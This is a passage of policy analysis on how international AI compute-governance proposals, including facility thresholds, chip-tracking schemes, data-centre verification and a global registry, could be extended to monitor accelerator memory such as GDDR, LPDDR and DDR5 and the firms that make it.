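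One provision already covers every memory type on an accelerator. It requires a cluster to be in a monitored facility if its computing power or total accelerator memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which for memory is 1,280 GB. Fourteen RTX PRO 6000 cards (1,344 GB in total) or two Qualcomm AI200 cards (1,536 GB) would exceed the memory limit. The provision might not cover server processors with DDR, because their memory does not belong to an accelerator, and it helps only after someone has found the cluster.

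To monitor memory makers, the draft would need an annex that lists the relevant memory types or, better, sets a performance limit that also covers new types. A limit of 30 GB/s per chip would include GDDR6 at 56 GB/s or more, GDDR7, and the fastest LPDDR5X at about 43 GB/s. It would exclude DDR5, whose chips reach about 16 GB/s, and everything older. Makers could evade the limit by selling LPDDR in narrower packages, so the annex should measure bandwidth per die as well as per package. Excluding DDR5 would mean inspectors don't have to cover the largest market, but they would miss servers that combine many DDR5 channels. The draft would also have to require reports of sales between members, which it currently does not.

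Baker and colleagues instead propose verifying the location and owner of random samples of AI chips from manufacture until destruction. Their scheme targets projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. The type of memory on each chip would not matter, provided the definition of an AI chip included cards with GDDR and LPDDR. The scheme already includes the records of data centre suppliers as supplementary evidence, and memory makers' records could be added. If a board maker bought far more GDDR than its declared cards needed, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

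Harack and colleagues concentrate on data centres, where they want purpose-built devices to check what the chips are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison also lists fab inspections and production tracking among the measures in the Harack report, but its summary mentions only AI-specialised chips and does not single out memory. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will be able to split training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so a treaty has to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Memory accounts that cannot reveal a loss below tens of thousands of accelerators would be of little use for that. They could better support a cap on a country's total hardware.

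The registry in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would need the least rewriting. It would require chip manufacturers, fabs and semiconductor suppliers to report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body, which would check the reports through regular and surprise audits. Inspectors would want almost exactly the same information from Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and CXMT. But the registry covers only high-performance AI chips, so memory makers would have to report only if its definition also named the memory those chips use.
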